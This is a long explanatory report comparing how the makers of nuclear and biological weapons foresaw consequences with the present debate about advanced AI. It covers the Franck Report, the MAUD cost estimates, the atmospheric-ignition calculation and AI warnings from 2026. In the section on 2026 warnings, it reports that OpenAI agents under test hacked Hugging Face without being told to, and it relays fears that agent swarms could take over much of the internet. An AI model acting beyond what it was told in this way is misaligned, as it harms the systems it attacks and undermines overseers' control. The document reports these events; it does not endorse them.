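# Nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI: what the history of weapons research shows about foreseeing consequences

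## What is being compared, and why?

Nuclear and biological weapons both grew out of open research. Physicists in the 1930s were trying to understand the atom, as bacteriologists before them had tried to understand disease. Governments later used this research to make weapons. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also began as civilian science, and some of the people who build it now warn that it could do harm on a similar scale. These parallels explain the interest in the older cases, which offer a long and fairly well documented record of what the makers of a dangerous technology foresaw and what became of their warnings.

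### Nuclear weapons

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, the nucleus usually splits into two lighter ones, a process called fission. Each fission releases tens of millions of times more energy than burning a single atom of carbon, along with two or three free neutrons that can split further nuclei. If every fission causes two more, the number doubles at each step. After 80 doublings, which take about a millionth of a second in a bomb, it reaches 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. This is called an explosive chain reaction. A power reactor keeps the average at exactly one new fission for each old one, so its output stays steady. A fission bomb, the kind that destroyed Hiroshima, gets its energy from the chain reaction alone. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to make light hydrogen nuclei fuse together,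 and it can be far more powerful because designers can keep adding fusion fuel. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, while the largest American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo in 1954, reached 15 million tons.

A bomb needs a minimum amount of enriched uranium or plutonium, because neutrons escape from a smaller lump before they can split atoms. Both materials are slow and expensive to make, and the plants that make them are hard to hide, which is why much of nuclear arms control is possible.

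### Biological weapons

A biological weapon is a germ, or a poison produced by a living thing, that someone prepares and spreads to harm people, animals or crops. This definition depends mostly on purpose. A team developing a vaccine has to grow the germ, find out how it enters the body and learn how it passes from one host to the next. A weapons team would want to know the same things and would use much of the same equipment. Specialists call such work dual use, meaning that it can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

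The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to hold biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it doesn't list specific germs. Whether a laboratory breaks the rule therefore depends largely on the purpose of its work, and the treaty created no inspectorate to check compliance. The hardest disputes concern gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism new or enhanced properties. Some virologists do this to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. Critics respond that the experiments could themselves produce a dangerous strain.

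### Advanced AI

Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Such a model is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers. Developers feed the network text, images and computer code, have it predict what comes next, and adjust the numbers slightly after each error. Further rounds of training reward useful answers and completed tasks. The resulting numbers are called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Developers don't program the model's abilities line by line, so they have to test it to find out what it can do.

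AI research needs data, skilled researchers, electricity and, above all, compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. A handful of private companies have most of the compute, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 60 specialists in February 2026, compares more than $400 billion of investment in AI data centres with less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The sums are only loosely comparable, because data centres also serve much ordinary commerce. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, so the $50 billion figure makes sense only in present-day money. The participants put more weight on who funds the work,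 since states developed nuclear weapons and still control them, while private firms lead AI research, mainly for commercial reasons.

AI is also dual use, and one possible misuse is helping people make older kinds of weapons. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a model named Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. They add that several developers had recently restricted their systems because they could not rule out that the models might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. This is a cautious standard, well short of a finding that the models do give such help. Herzog and colleagues also observe that AI companies usually learn of a serious risk long before governments can respond to it.

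### How common the comparison is

Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, calls the nuclear comparison "ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debate and the press. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting also said that people in Washington often hold up the Manhattan Project as the model for AI. Neither source includes a count of how often the comparison is made, so these are the impressions of people who follow the debate closely.

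Comparisons between AI and nuclear history are easy to find, but speakers can use them to argue for opposite things. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an order setting up a federal programme to speed up science with AI. It describes the United States as in a race for technological dominance and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Exactly a year later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because somebody held the makers to account, and he asked for the same standard in AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Trump was referring to the mobilisation of a weapons programme, while Guterres was referring to the later regulation of a civilian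 industry.

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Mary Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) list both nuclear weapons and infectious diseases among the global risks that the world has governed before.

### What researchers have drawn from nuclear history

The fullest survey of this literature is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) by Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University. It reviews 43 works that use the nuclear domain to draw lessons for governing AI. Hatz searched two citation databases (Scopus and Web of Science), a preprint server and the open web, combining "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation". She used titles, abstracts and introductions to select English-language articles, preprints and policy papers that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She found further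 works in their reference lists. She interpreted the nuclear domain broadly, including Cold War rivalry as well as the technology and the treaties.

Hatz then left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely enough with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendation for AI, and works that argued only for extending existing agreements or law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons. These rules suit a survey of lessons, but they also bias it, because a scholar who studied nuclear history and decided that it held no lessons for AI might well make no recommendation and so be excluded. The 43 works therefore cannot show how many researchers find the comparison useful. Critics object that the two fields differ too much for the comparison to help. Hatz replies that several of its uses do not require the fields to be closely alike.

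She sorts the works into four problem areas:

1. **Early development and governance.** These studies deal with the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at control after the war, including the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. They disagree about secrecy. Katja Grace found that the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to keep fission research quiet had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord, pointing to Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the belief that they can keep their lead secret.
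2. **International security and strategy.** The concern here is rivalry between states, above all the United States and China. Most of the scholars decline to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, in which rivals build up weapons mainly in response to one another, because AI has so many uses outside war. Some of them still borrow nuclear concepts such as deterrence.
3. **International institutions and agreements.** Many authors discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, as a model for AI, and most of them stress its limits. Verification, or checking that parties keep an agreement, is the recurring difficulty. Several authors propose to keep track of advanced chips, much as inspectors keep track of uranium and plutonium.
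4. **Domestic safety regulation.** Here the source of lessons is the nuclear power industry, often together with aviation. Proposals include making developers show in advance that risks stay below a set limit, and requiring them to report accidents and near misses, events that could have caused a disaster but did not. Hatz finds this group the most recent in origin and "quite optimistic".

Earlier studies tended to take their precedents from the 1940s, when scientists were giving the first warnings, while many recent ones take theirs from the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later arms control. Hatz suspects AI is developing so fast that the most fitting precedent may change before researchers have finished studying the previous one.

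### Timeline

The AI record is short. *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a briefing from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), begins its chronology of AI regulation in 2017. The latest entry below is a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reported that Guterres asked governments there to agree by the following year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Each column is in date order, but entries in the same row do not correspond to each other.

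| Nuclear | Biological | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1938: Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission in Berlin | 1925: Geneva Protocol bans the use of biological weapons in war | 2017: Guterres warns the UN General Assembly about AI |
| 1942: Physicists at Berkeley ask whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere | 1943: United States opens a biological weapons laboratory at Camp Detrick | 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
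| June 1945: Franck Report warns of an arms race | 1969: President Nixon renounces biological weapons | March 2023: Open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |
| July–August 1945: First test, then the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 1972: Biological Weapons Convention opens for signature | 2023: UN advisory body calls for global governance of AI |
| 1946: United States presents the Baruch Plan to the UN | 1974: Biologists call for a moratorium on some gene-splicing experiments | 2024: UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact |
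| 1949: First Soviet test | 1975: Asilomar conference on gene splicing; the Convention enters into force | November 2025: President Trump launches the Genesis Mission |
| 1952: First test of a hydrogen device | 1979: Anthrax escapes from a Soviet military site at Sverdlovsk | 7 April 2026: Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos Preview |
| 1954: Castle Bravo test spreads fallout over inhabited islands | 1992: President Yeltsin admits the Soviet weapons programme | 8–9 April 2026: Experts meet at Asilomar on AI and nuclear and biological weapons |
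| 1957: IAEA begins work | 2012: Influenza researchers pause work on more transmissible bird flu | June 2026: UN scientific panel warns that AI could cause catastrophic harm |
| 1962: Starfish Prime high-altitude test; Cuban missile crisis | 2014: US government pauses funding for some gain-of-function research | July 2026: First UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| 1968: Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature | 2017: US government lifts the funding pause | September 2026: Technology executives sign a self-regulation agreement with President Trump |
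| 1983: "Nuclear winter" studies; false alarm in the Soviet warning system | 2024: Scientists warn against creating "mirror" bacteria | November 2026: Barbados summit on AI safety |

### Four kinds of foresight

The claim that scientists "failed to foresee" a consequence can mean four things, and each calls for a different remedy.

People may foresee a consequence and act on it. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg worried that splicing genes from one organism into another might create new hazards. They asked colleagues worldwide to hold off from certain experiments, and the field largely did so until scientists worked out safety rules at a conference the next year. A case counts as foreseen and acted on when the warning changed what people did, even if the danger later turned out to be smaller than they feared.

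Other consequences are foreseen and ignored. In June 1945 James Franck and six colleagues in the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory warned the US government that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would set off an arms race, and proposed a public demonstration of the bomb instead. The government bombed Hiroshima in August. "Ignored" here covers both warnings that officials never read and warnings that they weighed and overruled, and the historical record does not always show which happened.

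Other consequences were foreseeable, but nobody looked for them in the right way. The designers of Castle Bravo expected an explosion equivalent to about six million tons of TNT and got two and a half times as much. They had treated the more common form of lithium in the fuel as nearly inert and had not properly tested that assumption, though laboratories at the time could have done so. Hindsight makes it easy to call a consequence foreseeable, so that judgment needs evidence that the theory and instruments existed at the time and that someone had a reason to use them.

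Finally, some consequences cannot be foreseen with the knowledge of the time. When James Chadwick identified the neutron in 1932, he could not have foreseen that this would lead to a uranium bomb, because no one yet knew that uranium nuclei could split. Szilard, who came closest, conceived of a chain reaction in 1933 but did not know which element would sustain one, and spent years looking among the wrong ones.

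## What did the makers of the atomic bomb foresee?

Years before anyone knew how to make an atomic bomb, some of the scientists behind it expected a weapon that could destroy a city. In June 1945, a group in Chicago predicted the nuclear arms race and got its timing roughly right. The scientists' estimates of what the bomb would cost were much less accurate. Once the forecasts that a bomb would work reached the right people, governments acted on them, but they largely disregarded the forecasts of what would follow.

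### From Wells to Szilard

In H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, a physicist learns to release the energy of the atom in 1933, and airmen drop "atomic bombs" on the world's great cities in the 1950s. Wells had read about radioactivity and knew atoms held far more energy than any chemical explosive. He invented most of the rest, including bombs that go on exploding for days. He also imagined the war would shock nations into forming a world government, which did not happen.

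Physicists were more doubtful. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was right about the experiments of the time, in which researchers fired charged particles at atoms. Nearly all the particles missed, and the beam used far more energy than the few hits released. The newly discovered neutron offered another route, because it has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it.

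Leo Szilard was in London when he read about Rutherford's speech. By his own account, he thought of the neutron chain reaction while wondering whether Rutherford could be wrong. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Szilard quickly saw that it might lead to a bomb, partly because he had read Wells. He applied for a patent in 1934 and gave it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. Ord finds that the patent played no part in Britain's later decision to take atomic weapons seriously.

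Ord counts only one other physicist who had the same idea before 1939, Lev Landau in the Soviet Union. After news of fission spread, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week. Fermi's team had been splitting uranium since 1934 but believed it was making heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might be breaking apart, but she offered no proof and her paper had little influence. Fission was therefore foreseeable for several years before anyone looked for it in the right way.

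### How large a bomb, and at what price?

In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate that an explosive chain reaction would need 44 tons of uranium, or 13 tons if a surrounding layer reflected neutrons back in. No aircraft could have carried such a bomb. Niels Bohr, a leading nuclear theorist, said a bomb could never be built "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory".

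Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, reached a very different answer early in 1940. They considered nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons straight from fission, and calculated that "something like a pound or two" would be enough for a bomb. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, at least fifty times their estimate. Their conclusion still held, because an aircraft can also carry 50 kilograms.

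In a secret memorandum to the British government, Frisch and Peierls described a five-kilogram bomb with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite. They expected windborne radioactivity to kill many civilians and thought this might make the weapon unsuitable for Britain to use. They knew of no shelter that would protect people on a large scale. Frisch and Peierls argued that the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of a similar one, so Britain should start work on one even if it never meant to attack. This was an early statement of nuclear deterrence, but they did not anticipate that the first target would be a country without a bomb.

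The government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD committee, to examine the idea. It reported in July 1941. Ord compares its estimates with what the United States had built by 1945:

| | MAUD estimate, 1941 | American result, 1945 | Result divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in one bomb | 10 kg | About 51 kg (64 kg of uranium, 80% of it uranium-235) | About 5 |
| Explosive force | 3,600 tons of TNT | About 13,000 tons | About 4 |
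| Cost of the plant | $20 million | At least $870 million | More than 40 |
| Operating cost per bomb | $1.4 million | About $97 million | About 70 |

The Hiroshima bomb contained five times as much uranium-235 as the committee expected and released about four times as much energy, so the committee's estimate of the energy per kilogram was close. Ord's figure for the explosion is a little below the usual 15,000 tons of TNT, but both figures give a ratio of about four between the actual and expected energy.

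The same excuse does not apply to the cost estimates. Ord's operating figure is rough, since he divides spending to the end of 1945 by three bombs' worth of uranium, but even per kilogram the cost was about 14 times the estimate. Physicists could calculate from measurements of how uranium nuclei behaved, but they had no similar basis for estimating the cost of an industry that did not yet exist. The Americans also raised the cost by building several kinds of separation plant at once to save time. A correct estimate might well have ended the British proposal, though that is a guess.

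The MAUD report nearly failed because Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. He took the findings to the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who pressed the case in Washington. The United States went on to spend more than a hundred times as much on atomic work in the last three years of the war as in the three years before.

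### The Chicago forecast of an arms race

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the US government on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). The physicist Arthur Compton briefed the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory the next day (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). James Franck and six colleagues there finished their reply on 11 June.

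*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep its lead for more than a few years. Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940. Secrecy would weaken once the wartime staff went back to their universities, and the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the world's land, would almost certainly find uranium. Without an international agreement, the nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". Other nations might then take three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even.

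The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. The Chicago group was almost exactly right if overcoming the head start meant building a first bomb. It was also somewhat lucky, because Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project had sent home detailed designs. Ord reports estimates that espionage saved the Soviet programme one to two years, which suggests a first test in 1950 or 1951 without it. The group's second date is harder to judge, because the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used fusion in 1953, a year after the Americans, but its stockpile remained smaller than theirs until the 1970s.

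Like the Chicago scientists, two advisers whom Secretary of War Henry Stimson trusted got this right. In September 1944, nine months before the Franck report, Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and his deputy James Conant told Stimson that a capable rival could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, estimated up to twenty years.

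Franck and his colleagues were less accurate about the weapons themselves. They thought a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might exist "ten years hence". The Nagasaki bomb reached about 21,000 tons less than two months later, and the Castle Bravo test, within the ten years, was about 700 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. They also feared that a rival who felt outgunned would be tempted to attack by surprise, and they wanted experts to study how to disperse American industry and city populations. But no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Edward Teller, another physicist on the project, suggested in July 1945 that using the bomb might improve the chances of peace by showing people how terrible it was, while most of his colleagues feared the precedent it would set. Ord thinks using the bomb probably had both effects and cannot say which was stronger.

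The Chicago group proposed demonstrating the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust that international control required, a concern close to one Bohr had already raised with Roosevelt and Churchill. They told readers who thought control was hopeless that the United States should still delay the arms race and leave its rivals to work "on the basis of guesswork".

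Franck and his colleagues had much better grounds for expecting an arms race than for thinking that their plan would prevent one. The Soviet government expanded its programme straight after Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible, but a demonstration on an island would have proved the same thing. It had also expanded the programme in 1942, the year its spies reported that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb.

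### Why good warnings changed so little

Roosevelt had kept the scientists out of policy since 1941, when he responded to the MAUD findings Bush brought him by giving nuclear policy to a small committee of senior figures. Bush then told the atomic scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. Ord calls this "a large mistake". He thinks the government should have asked the scientists for written advice while making clear that it need not follow it, as it later did with the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

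Groves also compartmentalised the work, so that most people knew only what their own task required. Few of the more than 125,000 people employed at the project's peak knew what they were making. Franck and his colleagues described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware. They could not take their case to Congress or the newspapers without breaking the law. Their report was secret, and military censors later inked out or altered several passages. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) discusses these changes. The censors changed one estimate of how much more destructive the bomb was than existing rocket weapons from a million times to a thousand.

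Other scientists disagreed with the report, which also arrived ten days after the Interim Committee reached its conclusion. The committee had asked Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton whether a demonstration could persuade Japan to surrender. In the Scientific Panel's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), the four answered on 16 June that they could propose no demonstration "likely to bring an end to the war". They added that scientists had no "special competence" in solving political and military problems. Officials also had a serious argument for using the bombs, since many expected an invasion of Japan to kill far more people.

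Szilard tried once more on 17 July, the day after the first test. He and 69 co-signers petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the terms of surrender and refused them. They also asked him to weigh the danger of an arms race. Truman never saw the petition. Ord writes that it went through James Byrnes, the new secretary of state, who opposed it. The more usual account is that Compton passed it to the army, Groves held it until 1 August, and Stimson's office then filed it. Truman and his allies warned Japan in the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July but did not mention a new kind of weapon.

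Byrnes had met Szilard earlier that year and, in Szilard's recollection, told him that the project had cost two billion dollars and that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. Franck and his colleagues countered this argument by pointing out that the public accepted that the United States held large stocks of poison gas without using them, and that the new plants could go on to produce power and radioactive materials for peaceful purposes. Ord regards Byrnes's argument as a sunk cost fallacy (treating money already spent as a reason to continue), or else as vanity or electoral calculation.

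### Warnings from AI companies in 2026

The most prominent warnings from AI developers in 2026 concern the automation of AI research. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier". The letter says that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. One OpenAI employee compared the danger to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

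Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, read the letter as a request to prepare the tools for slowing AI down later. That reading is more accurate than Gold's (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, which presented the letter as a demand to slow AI down. The modest aim helped attract signatories who disagree with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

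*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) set out the fear behind the letter in September. In the paper, an "intelligence explosion" means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do it faster, until years of progress take months or less. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to a Greek news article, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

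Whether this happens depends largely on a quantity they call *r*, the returns to research effort. New advances become harder to find as a field matures, but better AI also adds to the research workforce. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the added workforce outweighs the growing difficulty, and fades if *r* is below 1. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

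Those are large conditions, as the paper acknowledges. It has limited data on *r*, mixed evidence on whether a shortage of compute would hold research back, and no direct evidence on how much slow steps, such as training runs of three months or more, would do so. The MAUD committee, in a similar position, did well where it could calculate from measurements and badly where it had to guess at a process nobody had yet run on a large scale. Much of the case for an intelligence explosion depends on guesses of this second kind.

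Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the letter and called for a slower pace now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because in July OpenAI agents under test had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at global agreement. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, and reported that evaluators had started work at Anthropic.

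Szilard's petition had 70 signatures and stayed secret until long after the war. The AI warnings were public from the day they appeared, and some came from people who run AI companies, whereas in 1945 Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, disagreed with Szilard. Company heads can also act on their own warnings to some extent. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's evaluators.

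Publicity did not persuade the governments that mattered most. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei's essay gave some grounds for that charge, since he also wants to keep advanced chips from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* noted. The warnings may still have had some influence. Amodei points out that the White House accord with technology companies, signed later in September, encouraged steps similar to his evaluators.

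### Are the AI warnings self-interested?

Alberto notes that some readers thought slowing down was nowhere near enough, while others took Amodei's essay for "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO". That suspicion has some basis. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a share offering. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful. Quartz wrote of an earlier Amodei essay that it "also reads as a positioning statement". Rules that limit the pace of development could also protect the companies already in front. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation that suits it.

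This objection is weaker against the warnings than against the remedies. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack itself, despite some harm to its reputation, and several of Chan's co-authors work at universities with no AI product to sell. A company's advice on who should slow down, and by how much, deserves more suspicion, because the answer affects its own profits. The scale of investment adds to the pressure. According to a comparison cited by Chan and colleagues, leading AI companies are investing a larger share of American economic output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme did combined. Byrnes worried about what Congress would say if it got nothing for two billion dollars, and AI companies similarly have to satisfy investors, many of whom expect rapid growth.

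It is too early to judge the 2026 forecasts. Amodei's six to twelve months end between March and September 2027. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations will be easier to check than Amodei's forecast, because he said only that a swarm *could* do such damage, so a year without it would not prove him wrong.

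## How was the danger of igniting the atmosphere ruled out?

In 1942, physicists asked whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could set off fusion in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Theirs was the one Manhattan Project estimate that could have ended the world if it was wrong. They calculated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and they were right. It is less clear how certain they should have been, because in 1954 scientists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, badly misjudged the reactions inside a hydrogen bomb.

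### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer led a group of about eight physicists at Berkeley who were studying whether a fission bomb could ignite a larger bomb made of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller asked what the explosion would do to the air. Nearly four-fifths of air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb made the air hot enough for nitrogen to fuse, the energy released might heat the air next to it enough to fuse as well, and the reaction might spread around the world. Teller had a similar worry about hydrogen in the oceans.

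Oppenheimer took the train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, about the danger. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run any chance of ending mankind. Hans Bethe, who soon headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described what happened next in a 1991 interview published in the science writer John Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe checked whether nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react and found it "incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. According to Ord, the danger had appeared only because Teller's first assumptions were so pessimistic. Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, a specialist whom Bethe considered a very good calculator. Bethe said that Compton never saw his work or Konopinski's and went on worrying.

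German leaders faced a similar question. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg would not promise him that a fission chain reaction could be controlled. Hitler joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire. Philip Ball points out in Nautilus that Germany failed to build a bomb because its physicists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war, not because of this danger.

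### The argument of report LA-602

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. A nuclear fire can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. They therefore calculated a safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

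A value above 1 means that the fire dies out.

To estimate the energy gained from fusion, the physicists looked for the most dangerous reaction. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and a helium nucleus, releasing 17.7 million electron volts, a little under a tenth of the energy of one fission. They assumed that every reaction released this much, although many would release less. They also assumed that nuclei reacted whenever they collided with enough energy, although many would bounce apart. Nobody had measured the true rate, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure.

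The losses depend on electrons, which in air this hot have come loose from their atoms. Fast nuclei pass energy to the electrons in collisions, and the electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that nearly all of it escapes without heating anything nearby.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" found that heated air would lose energy faster than nuclear reactions released it at every temperature it considered. The safety factor, the ratio of losses to gains, was in the thousands at lower temperatures but fell as the air got hotter. Its lowest value was about 1.6, at a little over 100 billion degrees, and the paper called this narrowing of the margin "disquieting".

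They then asked whether a bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The helium nuclei from the reaction travel about 57 metres before they stop, so a much smaller fireball would lose its energy to the cold air around it. A sphere of air with that radius contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. To heat it enough, a bomb would have to fission about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium and put all the energy into the air. They thought that at most 1% of the energy would heat the air, so the bomb would have to fission 150,000 tonnes. The bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, fissioned little more than one kilogram.

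A further obstacle to ignition would arise in a larger fireball, where escaping radiation would also collide with hot electrons and carry off some of their energy. This process is related to the effect for which Compton had won his Nobel Prize.

Even so, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" did not claim to prove the point beyond doubt. It said that some less simple kind of burning might conceivably keep itself going, and that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres could spread disastrous radioactive contamination. It called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

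Later work supported them. Measurements published in 1976 suggest that nitrogen nuclei react less than half as readily as they had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that no explosion could ignite the Earth's air or oceans. They calculated that igniting an ocean would require water with about twenty times as much deuterium as seawater contains, and a bomb with the force of 20 trillion tons of TNT.

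### Was the report written before the first test?

LA-602 is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, although popular accounts often suggest that it cleared the way for the test. For example, HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) puts the report six months before Trinity. A notice from a Polish physics institute, IF PAN, dates it to April 1946, which is also after the test.

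The physicists already had an answer before the Trinity test. Bethe had done a calculation in 1942, and Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943, which historians know mainly from references to it. The wartime argument was probably similar to the one in LA-602, but it may have been less complete. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had required extrapolating further from known facts. He was defending the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make this comparison.

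Bethe told Horgan that at Trinity he was completely certain the atmosphere would not ignite. He worried instead that the bomb might fizzle because of a part he had helped to design. Fermi offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe took as a joke to relieve the tension. James Conant, who was also watching, briefly thought it had caught fire because the flash lasted so much longer than he expected.

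### Where "three in a million" comes from

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, based on an interview with Compton. In a passage reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that the calculated figure was "slightly less" than this limit, but did not say what it was or who had produced it.

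Later writers changed both the meaning and the size of Buck's figure. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as the calculated probability. Horgan gives "slightly less" than one in three million, which is nine times smaller. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues give less than three in 100,000, ten times larger than Buck's figure, though they call the story apocryphal.

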